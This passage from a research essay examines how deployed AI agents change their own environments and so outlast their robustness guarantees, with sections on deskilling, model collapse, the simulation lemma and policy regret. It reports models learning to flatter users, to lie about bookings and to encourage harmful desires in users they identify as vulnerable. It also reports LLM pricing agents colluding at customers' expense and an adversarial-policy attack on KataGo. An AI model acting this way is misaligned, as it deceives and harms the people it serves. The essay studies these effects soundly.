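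In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as an urge to take drugs. Only 2 percent of them would approve of a reply that encouraged it. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful desires, while behaving properly with the rest.

The researchers tried to fix this in two ways. They used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking. They also mixed in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

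Safety clearly suffered in this experiment as the model adapted to the simulated users, but the environment did not change, because those users rated replies the same way throughout. The result matters for self-caused shift because a company that trains on feedback from deployment lets its current users shape the next version of its model.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, measured how much the mix of users affects a model trained to please them. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on simulated users and varied, from 0 to 50 percent, the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The model could not see what any user wanted. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

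Before this training, the model cleared 34 percent of the at-fault posters. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of users seeking validation raised that figure by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish the two groups of posters about as well as before, but it was more likely to clear posters in either group. Asking for honesty made no measurable difference. Across the runs that included validation-seekers, the share cleared rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. When users' goals were visible to the model during training, it mostly flattered those who wanted validation, much as in the earlier experiment.

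At that rate, if validation-seekers went from a quarter of a chatbot's users to half, retraining would lead it to absolve 8 to 11 percent more of the at-fault posters. A flattering chatbot might well attract such users, and each new version would then flatter everyone more. Zhang and colleagues show, for simulated users, that the mix of users affects the model, but they did not test whether the model affects who uses it.

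In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after it reached all users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had added users' ratings to the reward signals and believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

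The harm was real, but a few days are too short for users' reactions to have caused it. A slower change in how people used ChatGPT may have made it worse. OpenAI says people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Improvements to ChatGPT probably encouraged the new use, but OpenAI offers no comparison that would separate this effect from a general change in habits.

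Some users began using chatbots only for practical tasks after they noticed the chatbots flattering them, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (*User Detection and Response Patterns*, 2026). If many users did this, a growing share of the remaining conversations about personal matters would come from people who had not noticed the flattery or did not mind it. The study relies on what users wrote about themselves, so it cannot show how common this is.

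### Words that people pick up from chatbots

The best evidence that language models have changed people's behaviour concerns vocabulary. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of these models, such as "significant", had become more frequent both in abstracts and in talks at machine-learning conferences. However, speakers may read from a script that a chatbot helped write, so we cannot tell from the talks whether their own vocabulary changed.

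Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had identified as unscripted conversations. For each word that ChatGPT uses unusually often, they built a synthetic control by combining the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The control estimates how often people would have used the word if ChatGPT had not appeared.

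In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent more frequent than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 percent confidence interval: 22 to 63 percent). Use of 28 of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT also rose, though the rise was statistically credible for only 13. In sports podcasts, "delve" became slightly less frequent.

An experiment with 496 people supports the claim that chatbots cause changes in people's word choice. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that was secretly set to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent of the time. Since the researchers chose the chatbot's words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference.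 The experiment did not test whether the effect lasts for months.

By the end of the data, "delve" had fallen to 15 percent below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-4o for free, and many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Speakers may have heard it less often or begun to avoid it. Other words favoured by language models, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their earlier levels.

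Yakura and colleagues show that the environment changed and make a good case that ChatGPT caused the change, but they did not measure any effect on how well chatbots work. A chatbot can presumably handle a user who says "delve". Software that uses such words to detect AI writing might be affected more, because its designers assumed that people rarely use them.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

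Lost skill is more serious because many safety arguments assume that a person will catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI misses 10 tumours in every 100 and a doctor catches 6 of those 10. Together they miss 4. If the doctor gets out of practice and catches only 4, they miss 6, or 50% more, even though the AI is as accurate as before. Trivedi and colleagues add that if the AI also learns from the doctor's confirmations, it may never correct the errors they both make.

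The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy and involves an image-recognition system, not a language model. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared how often Polish doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, before and after the doctors were exposed to AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

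The study shows a drop but can't establish its cause, because it had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI over the same period. Other changes in the clinics could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), Sánchez likewise treats this kind of evidence as too weak to establish how large or lasting such effects are.

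Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, then followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. Yuichi Mori is an author of both studies, so the contrast between them is not a dispute between opposing groups of researchers. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

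| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. This does not rule out a modest loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes odds of detection up to 24 percent lower than before. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 procedures in the final phase. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so this study also cannot fully separate the effects of AI and time.

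Randomised experiments with chatbots give better evidence of cause, but their results conflict. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading tasks. Those who had an AI assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it performed worse and gave up more often than those who never had one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes that found the opposite. Among its 211 participants, those who had had access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and most of that gain remained a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm once the assistant was gone, and a modest benefit for less educated participants.

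How people use the assistant may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's participants gained most if they asked for explanations, and lost their gains if they had the assistant write text for them. But the participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn anyway. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer to isolating the cause by varying the price of help with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores were too optimistic. An employer who tests staff only while they are using AI could likewise overestimate what they can do without it.

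*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help with mathematics lowered high-school students' later unaided scores, while a tutor designed to guide them through the work largely avoided this. The assistant's design may therefore give developers some control over how users change. The randomised experiments show that an assistant can change its users, for better or worse, but not that the person and the assistant together eventually do worse than the tests predicted, the result that would break a guarantee.

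### Institutions that rewrite their rules

An institution can quickly change the consequences of an action. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Uploading such a track therefore no longer gives it the same chance of reaching listeners, which is a change in the transition rule in the strict sense.

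Deezer's policy of excluding AI tracks from its recommendations was clearly a response to AI music as a whole. A company could have tested its music generator carefully and still had its tracks excluded because of what other companies' generators produced. It is harder to measure how much the policy reduced listening to AI tracks. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, but listeners might have ignored most of these tracks even if Deezer had recommended them.

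An institution can also disappear. The website decomp.dev served hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. By October 2026, many were using AI for this. That month, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* reported that the site was closing and that its operators blamed AI for breaking the community side of the work. This change in the environment hurt the community but probably not the AI agents' ability to reconstruct games, because they can check their results automatically against the original program.

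Job applications come closer to meeting all three conditions. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers whose applications addressed the particular job, but only before language models became available. A tailored letter used to signal effort and ability, and it lost this value once anyone could produce one in seconds.

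A writing assistant trained on the letters that won jobs before 2022 would write the kind of letter that used to work, but employers would no longer reward it. This is the self-undermining pattern that Trivedi and colleagues describe. It depends on many applicants using such tools, since a single applicant with one would have kept the advantage. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison on a single site, so other changes in the market may have contributed. Galdin and Silbert also used an economic model to estimate the harm to others. In the model, if written applications carried no information about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

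### Agents that set prices against each other

When two companies both use AI to set prices, each program is part of the other's environment, which changes what each should do. In an invented example, two shops sell the same product, which they get for free. Each day 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Both shops charge 10, so each earns 500 a day. An agent trained on a log in which the rival never changed its price would cut its own price to 9, predicting earnings of 900 a day.

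If the rival is an agent that matches any price cut the next day, the first agent earns 900 on the day it cuts its price and 450 a day after that. Over n days it earns 450 + 450n, compared with 500n if it leaves its price alone. The totals are equal after nine days, and beyond that the agent would have earned more by not cutting its price. Two agents that learn this will keep their prices high without communicating.

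Trivedi and colleagues cite Calvano and colleagues (2020), who found that simple learning algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran similar experiments with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Their agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the instructions substantially changed how high prices went, and the agents seemed to keep prices high partly to avoid starting a price war.

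In these experiments, each agent's actions change its environment, and the researchers control everything else, so the cause is clear. The agents do better as a result, at their customers' expense. A guarantee about the seller's profit would still hold, but a guarantee that the agent will not harm consumers could fail even if the agent had passed every test against rivals with fixed prices. How far these results apply to real markets is uncertain, because new competitors can enter and regulators can intervene.

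### Models that learn from other models' output

Language models learn mostly from text on the web, and a growing share of that text comes from other language models. Each generation can therefore change what the next one learns from. People add to this effect by choosing which AI-generated texts and images to share.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which both the model and its users' preferences change. In each round, the model produces several candidates and a user picks one. The developer trains the next model on the picks, possibly mixed with a fixed set of reference data, such as human writing. Users' preferences then move a little towards what the new model produces.

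A simplified version with fixed preferences shows why the mixture matters. Suppose a model writes in either a plain or a flowery style, and users who see one of each pick the flowery text 60 percent of the time. If a share p of the output is flowery and each user sees two samples, the share of flowery texts among the picks is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6 = 1.2p − 0.2p².

The first term covers the cases where both samples are flowery, and the second covers those where only one is. If the flowery share starts at 50 percent and the model trains only on the picks, the share rises to 55 percent after one round, 60 after two and 89 after ten, and the plain style eventually disappears. If half of each round's training data is instead reference data split equally between the two styles, the flowery share settles at about 55 percent.

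Wei and colleagues prove that something similar happens when users' preferences also change. Without reference data, a single type of output can take over completely, and which type does so depends on which had a large enough advantage at the start. Users come to prefer that type, so the loss of the others would not show up in their ratings. With enough reference data, the model and its users always converge to the same mixture from any starting point. The researchers confirmed this with image generators and with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The theory assumes that users' preferences drift towards the model's output, so it is not evidence that they do.

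Measurements of real web text point to a slower and less dramatic change. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three large collections of web pages used to train language models. In the two that extend beyond 2022, a detector's estimate of the share of AI-generated text stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT and then rose sharply. Thomas et al. also trained a separate small model on each year's text. Each model predicted text less well the further it was from the model's training year, and did worse on later text than on earlier text.

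The environment has changed, AI has probably contributed, and models become less accurate on newer text. But the same loss of accuracy appears in the third collection, which ends before AI-generated text became common. Vocabulary, topics and sentence structure had been shifting since 2013, and the largest jump came in 2017, when the archive behind all three collections began to include more websites.

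## Do robustness guarantees expire first where they matter most?

The claim that safety guarantees lapse first where the stakes are highest is an inference, since none of the studies of deployed systems measured how long a guarantee lasted. The reasoning is that capable and widely used agents provoke larger reactions, which carry the world out of the uncertainty set sooner, and that these agents can also do the most damage. Some of this follows from the mathematics, but the rest depends on choices by engineers, companies and institutions.

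### How a small shift adds up

An agent that plans far ahead can lose a lot from a small change in its environment. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the true transition probabilities differ from the model's by at most e in total variation. This means that, whatever the agent does, at most a share e of the probability goes to different next states than the model predicts. The value of any given policy then differs between the model and the world by at most

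γe / (1 − γ)².

Researchers call this the simulation lemma, and Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual proof. Let D be the largest gap, over all starting states, between the policy's value in the world and its value in the model. The reward on the first step is the same in both. Everything after that counts γ times as much, and it can differ for two reasons. With probability at most e, the agent lands in a different state than the model predicts. Since every state is worth between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), this adds at most γe/(1 − γ) to the gap. The world and the model can also disagree by up to D about what happens from the new state onwards, which adds at most γD. Therefore

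D ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives the bound. The table shows it for e = 0.01, next to a tighter bound that Lobel and Parr prove.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Simulation lemma | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

Both bounds are upper limits, and the simulation lemma overstates the danger for far-sighted agents. It counts another 1 percent of the probability as misplaced at every step, so after more than 100 steps the total exceeds 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and actual distributions over states overlap, which is at least 0.99^t after t steps. No better bound is possible, because one pair of environments reaches it exactly. In the first, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the second, it has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving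 permanently to a state with no reward.

Permanent reactions can therefore do far more harm than temporary ones of the same size. In the offers example, one refusal has no effect on the next offer, so at γ = 0.99 a fall of 0.01 in the acceptance rate lowers the return by only 1. If each offer instead carried a 1 percent chance that the market would permanently ban the agent, the return would fall by about half.

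These bounds compare the same policy in two environments. If engineers choose the policy that is best in the model, it can fall short of the best policy for the world by up to twice the bound. Strong optimisers may also come closer to this worst case than weak ones. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) warn that an agent trained inside a learned simulator will find and exploit even tiny inaccuracies. A simulator that is 99 percent accurate on average may be wrong about one crucial transition, which the agent can learn to visit repeatedly.

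Their remedy is to train the simulator against whichever policy reveals the largest gap between simulated and real value. In control experiments, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for the policy. But their model assumes that the real world stays the same whichever policy runs in it, so the method can find existing errors but not those that deployment will create.

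### Why pessimism can miss a reaction

A pessimistic learner penalizes uncertain actions, but the penalty reflects only how sparse the data are, not whether the world is changing. Chen and colleagues describe a version for Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action directly from experience. In their version, the penalty is proportional to 1/√n after n observations, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller.

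The penalty is therefore smallest for the most familiar actions. Other people often know these actions best too, and counterparties can most easily learn to resist an offer they see every day.

In the offers example, suppose the engineers observe an acceptance rate of 0.75 and allow two standard errors, 2√(0.75 × 0.25/n), on either side. As before, the acceptance rate falls by 0.4 times the agent's reach.

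| Offers in the log | Margin on each side | Guaranteed return | Reach at which the guarantee lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.087 | 6.6 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 0.0087 | 7.4 | 2.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00087 | 7.5 | 0.22% |

More data lets the engineers guarantee a higher minimum, but that guarantee fails much sooner as the agent's market share grows. When the agent has 10 percent of the market, it earns 7.1, which still meets the guarantee based on 100 offers but falls short of the one based on 10,000.

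The log may already include some of the reaction. If human sellers made the same offers across the market for years, counterparties had time to learn to resist them, and the rate of 0.75 reflects that resistance. Pessimism fails to account for a reaction when the agent does something familiar more often, more predictably or in more places than anyone did in the period the log covers.

### How long a guarantee lasts

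Dividing a guarantee's margin by the speed of the self-caused shift gives a simple estimate of how long the guarantee will hold. The margin is how far the environment can move in the harmful direction before it leaves the uncertainty set. The speed is the response strength multiplied by how fast the agent's reach grows.

With a margin of 0.05 and a response strength of 0.4, an agent whose reach grows by one percentage point a month lowers acceptance by 0.004 a month, so its guarantee lasts 12.5 months. If its reach grows by five points a month, the guarantee lasts 2.5 months. If the agent is also more capable and this doubles the response strength to 0.8, the guarantee lasts five or six weeks. On these assumptions the inference is correct, because the agent that spreads fastest and provokes the strongest reaction has the shortest guarantee.

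*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a booking agent passes its tests in a market with a handful of other agents. Six months later, it may face dozens of competitors whose strategies have adapted to it, in a market where faster responses are expected. The six-month figure is illustrative. In the offers example, a guarantee would last six months if reach grew by about two points a month.

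*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a different rule, in which an agent's certified robustness decays exponentially with the time since its last certification. At a decay rate of 10 percent a month, 55 percent of the original score remains after six months. This rule doesn't require measuring a reaction, but at a given decay rate, the score of an agent with millions of users falls as fast as that of one nobody uses. Random audits, which are more frequent for agents in higher tiers, partly make up for this. Exponential decay is also fastest at the start, whereas the guarantee in the offers example holds in full until the day the world leaves the set.

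Some agents also change quickly without growing in reach, because they rewrite their own prompts and tools or train on their own output. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) lists guarantees that engineers might want for such agents, including limits on how much they forget and assurances that each new policy is at least as good as the last. Researchers proved these guarantees under the assumption that tasks, evaluators and environments do not depend on the learner. A self-evolving agent violates that assumption because it helps produce the data it learns from and the evaluator that scores it.

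### When high stakes do not mean early expiry

Engineers can choose wider margins for more dangerous systems. To make the fast-growing agent's guarantee last 12.5 months instead of 2.5, they would have to widen the margin fivefold, to 0.25. With that margin, the robust agent would again take the standing deal and make no offers for anyone to react to. The guarantee would last, but when the agent's reach is small, the company's return would be nearly 1 lower than if the agent made offers.

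In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) found a practical limit to widening the margin. They made a simulated hopping robot plan for the worst disturbance within a chosen radius of each predicted state. When they changed the weight of the robot's torso, a larger radius helped at first, but results were stable between 0.045 and 0.075, and performance fell at 0.12.

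High stakes also need not come with a strong response from the environment. The controller of a chemical plant can cause a disaster, but the plant's pumps and valves do not learn its policy and adapt to it. Conversely, a music recommender may change its listeners' habits considerably while posing little danger. The inference is most plausible for agents whose stakes are high because they deal with many people who can gain by adapting, such as agents that set prices, grant loans or screen job applicants.

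Whether the guarantee lapses depends on the agent's final reach, while the speed of growth affects only when. If an agent gains five points of reach a month but levels off at 10 percent of the market, acceptance settles at 0.71 and the guarantee never lapses. An agent that gains only one point a month but keeps growing to 30 percent loses its guarantee after 12.5 months.

When counterparties react slowly, the guarantee lasts longer, but the agent has a larger share of the market when it lapses. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while new skills, routines and laws take weeks, months or years. If the fast-growing agent's counterparties react six months late, the guarantee lapses after 8.5 months instead of 2.5, when the agent has 42.5 percent of the market instead of 12.5 percent. Even if the company stops the agent's growth that day, acceptance will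 keep falling for another six months, to 0.58.

The calculation also assumes a steady response. Trivedi and colleagues point out that social arrangements can change rapidly once they cross a threshold. If counterparties do nothing until an agent has a fifth of the market and then organise a boycott, there is no earlier response from which to estimate how long the guarantee will last.

Pessimism can also make a guarantee hold for longer. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains that a pessimistic policy avoids actions for which the data are uninformative, even if their true value might be high. The policy therefore tends to stay close to the logged behaviour, which gives people little new to react to.

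In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) assume that the environment changes by at most a constant times the change in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Under this assumption, an agent that copied the previous sellers exactly would cause no shift, however many of them it replaced. Real counterparties might still react to learning that they were dealing with a machine, but the assumption rules this out because it lets the environment depend only on the policy.

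A pessimistic agent thus underestimates the reaction to actions that are common in the log, but avoids new actions that might provoke a larger reaction. Which effect matters more depends on how much the agent's actions differ from what people did before it was deployed.

### Guarantees that survive a reaction

Some guarantees never expire because they already allow for every reaction. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss subtracts 1, a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 averages zero against any opponent, even one that has read the player's program. Such a policy is called minimax because it minimizes the largest average loss an opponent can force.

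In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who plays its best response does exactly what the minimax calculation assumes. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) applies this to games with many steps. Against an opponent who always gives the most harmful response to the learner's current policy, the learner's best policy is its part of a Nash equilibrium.

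A robust Markov decision process is a game of this kind, in which the opponent picks the transition probabilities. In the basic model, the opponent picks once, before play starts. Grand-Clément shows that the floor also holds against an opponent who can choose again at every step, after seeing everything that has happened, if the uncertainty set is rectangular and the agent's policy is stationary. A set is rectangular if the probabilities for one state and action can vary independently of those for any other, and a policy is stationary if it depends only on the current state. The set in the offers example is rectangular and always making offers is a stationary policy, so that policy earns at least 7 even if counterparties change their acceptance rate every day in response to the agent, as long as the rate stays between 0.70 and 0.80.

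If the uncertainty set is not rectangular, the guaranteed minimum return can fail. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there are two states, and an agent earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The uncertainty set contains a world that always sends the agent to the first state, a world that always sends it to the second, and every mixture of the two. If one mixture applies throughout, the agent's total discounted return is at least 4.99 at γ = 0.9. But if the two worlds alternate so that the agent changes state at every step, it earns nothing, even though each step uses transition probabilities from the set.

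A policy that learns can have a higher guarantee than a stationary one but lose it more easily when the world changes. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) cites a result by Iyengar that, if the policy is stationary and the uncertainty set is rectangular, an opponent gains nothing from being able to change the transition probabilities over time. In a fixed world, however, the agent may do better with a policy that learns. This explains why, in the earlier example with two possible worlds, the learning policy beat constant coin-tossing when the world was fixed but did worse when it switched.

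Minimax reasoning is less useful outside zero-sum games. If a self-driving car treated all other drivers as opponents who want to hit it, its guarantee would hold whatever they did, but its best policy might be to stay parked. Most people adapt to an agent for their own benefit, which may harm the agent a little or even help it, so planning for the worst possible response can give up a lot for no gain.

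Even in a zero-sum game, a highly capable agent may play far from the minimax strategy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human when it searches enough moves ahead. Researchers trained opposing programs to beat it, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo when it searched enough to be superhuman, although amateurs could beat the opposing programs. Human experts then learned the strategy and used it to consistently beat several superhuman programs.

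The rules of Go stayed the same, but KataGo began to face players who had studied its weaknesses. Its record against ordinary opponents did not guarantee any minimum level of performance against these players. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) argues that Go should be an especially favourable case for robustness, because it is zero-sum and programs far exceed humans in average play, yet it still describes good worst-case performance as an unsolved problem.

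A hard limit on an agent's actions can also hold however others react to the agent. If a bank caps a purchasing agent's spending at 1,000 a day, no counterparty can trick the agent into paying more, however well it understands the agent's policy. The limit has to be outside the agent's control. It also applies to each agent separately, so ten thousand copies could still spend 10 million a day between them, which might be enough to raise the prices they all pay.

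### Learning against an opponent that remembers

A minimax guarantee gives little information about how well an agent does against opponents who are less than fully hostile. Learning theorists usually measure this by regret, the difference between the agent's total loss and the loss of the best single action in hindsight. The standard definition keeps the opponent's past reactions fixed in this comparison. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the player secretly switches actions while the opponent keeps reacting to the original ones.

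An algorithm can even achieve low regret of this kind by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one action always provokes the opponent into imposing the maximum loss on every choice in the next round. A player who keeps taking that action suffers the maximum loss in every round after the first, but ordinary regret stays small because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead. It compares the player's loss with the loss from playing one action from the beginning, with the opponent reacting to that action throughout:

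policy regret = expected loss of the actions played − the lowest loss that any one action would have had if played in every round.

"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proves that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent. Suppose the player has probability p of taking action y in the first round. The opponent imposes no loss in that round, then a loss of 1 in every later round only if the player began with y. Over T rounds the player expects to lose p(T − 1), while a player who always took some other action would lose nothing. With two actions, one of them has a probability of at least 1/2 in the first round, so the expected policy regret over 1,000 rounds can be at least 499.5. Ordinary regret is zero, because it holds the player's earlier actions fixed, and every action then has the same loss in each round.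 A client who permanently blacklists a supplier after one bad first offer behaves much like this opponent.

The result changes if the opponent has a limited memory. Arora and colleagues consider opponents whose reaction depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. The player picks an action, repeats it for a block of rounds longer than m, and then treats the average loss over the block as a single observation. After the first m rounds of each block, the opponent reacts as if the player had always taken that action. With k actions, a standard learning algorithm modified in this way has a policy regret of at most about

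(m + 1) × (7k ln k)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With two actions and a memory of one round, it is at most about 0.43 after a thousand rounds and 0.043 after a million. With a memory of ten rounds, the bound after a million rounds is about 0.23. For a million rounds the algorithm uses blocks of 47 rounds, so the theorem doesn't cover an opponent who remembers the last 100.

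Low ordinary regret does not guarantee low policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that, against some opponents that remember only two rounds, every sequence of actions with low ordinary regret has high policy regret, and every sequence with low policy regret has high ordinary regret. A learner can therefore achieve low ordinary regret by behaving in a way that keeps its opponents hostile.

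Nguyen-Tang and Arora extend the analysis to Markov games, where limiting the opponent's memory is no longer enough to make efficient learning possible. If the opponent can change how it reacts between episodes, the experience the learner needs may grow exponentially with episode length. If the opponent's rule is fixed but it can respond differently to every policy, the learner may have to try nearly all of them. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, or about a million billion. Efficient learning becomes possible if the opponent is also consistent, meaning it responds similarly to similar policies. Regret then grows only in proportion to √T.

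Institutions often don't meet these conditions. A town that closes its streets to through traffic may keep them closed long after the navigation apps change their advice, and a regulator may ignore a practice for years and then ban it outright. Appel and Kosoy avoid the impossibility results by comparing the agent with a weaker benchmark, the best return it could have guaranteed in the worst case. The more reactions the model allows, the lower that benchmark may be.

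### When the guarantee lapses but the agent still works

A guarantee lapses when its assumptions become false, though the agent may still work. In classical assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that a component behaves properly if its surroundings meet certain conditions, and any violation of those conditions voids the guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues instead for contracts that weaken in proportion to the violation.

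The offers example allows a contract of this kind. Each fall of 0.01 in acceptance below 0.70 lowers the floor by 0.1. At a reach of 15 percent, acceptance is 0.69 and the agent earns 6.9, so the original guarantee of 7 is false, but a company that relied on it is only slightly worse off. A proportional contract may be much less reassuring for an agent that plans far ahead, since a 1 percent error in the transition probabilities could halve the return at γ = 0.99. Acceptance can also leave the set by rising. If it rose to 0.85, the assumption would be false, but the agent would earn more than the guaranteed 7.

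Performance in simulated robots often declines gradually as their environment changes. Herremans and colleagues trained a hopping robot and a robot arm in one environment, then changed physical properties such as mass, friction and damping. Planning for disturbances reduced the loss of performance in every case they tested, even though the method has no formal guarantee. The experiment shows that an agent can tolerate a changed environment without such a guarantee. It doesn't show that an agent can tolerate people who look for its weaknesses, as KataGo's opponents did, because the changes did not depend on what the robot did.

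Engineers have time to act between the guarantee's lapse and the agent's failure, but a company that monitors only whether the agent is still the best option will not notice the lapse. In the offers example, the guarantee lapses when the agent's reach is 12.5 percent, and the standing deal becomes better than the agent at 25 percent. An agent that gains one point of reach a month takes 12.5 months to go from the first threshold to the second. One that gains five points a month takes 2.5 months, which may be less time than the engineers need to collect new data and test a replacement.

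## Can retraining or foresight bring the model back in line with the world?

When a model goes out of date, engineers usually retrain it on newer data. This ought to work better when the agent itself caused the change than when the change came from outside, because a company can deploy a policy, watch how people react and adjust, but it can't rerun a recession to study it. If the same policy always draws the same reaction, the agent can learn that reaction like any other pattern. The first guarantee may no longer hold, but after a few rounds the engineers could prove a new one that does.

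### Retraining on the reaction

Researchers describe the reaction with a distribution map. For a model with settings θ, the map gives D(θ), the distribution of data that engineers will see after they deploy the model. The map doesn't specify why the data change. Drivers might avoid a road, for example, or loan applicants might rewrite their forms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the map assumes the environment has no memory, so deploying the same model always produces the same distribution of data.

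The risk of a model on some data is its average loss there. Repeated retraining chooses, in each round, the model with the lowest risk on the data that the previous model produced:

θ_next = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_now)).

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining reaches such a model under a condition on three quantities:

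- The response strength ε is how far the data move for each unit of change in θ.
- The smoothness β is how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- The convexity c is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. If c is large, a small change in the data cannot move the best model far.

If εβ/c is below 1, exactly one model is stable, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/c. If the ratio is 0.5, five rounds leave at most 1/32 of the initial distance.

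The proof compares two deployed models that differ by one unit. Their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least c, its lowest points on the two sets of data are at most εβ/c apart. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/c. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

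The traffic service that published each day's outcome as the next day's forecast was retraining in this sense. For squared error, β and c are equal, so the ratio equals the response strength, which was 0.6 in the case that converged and 1.5 in the case that did not.

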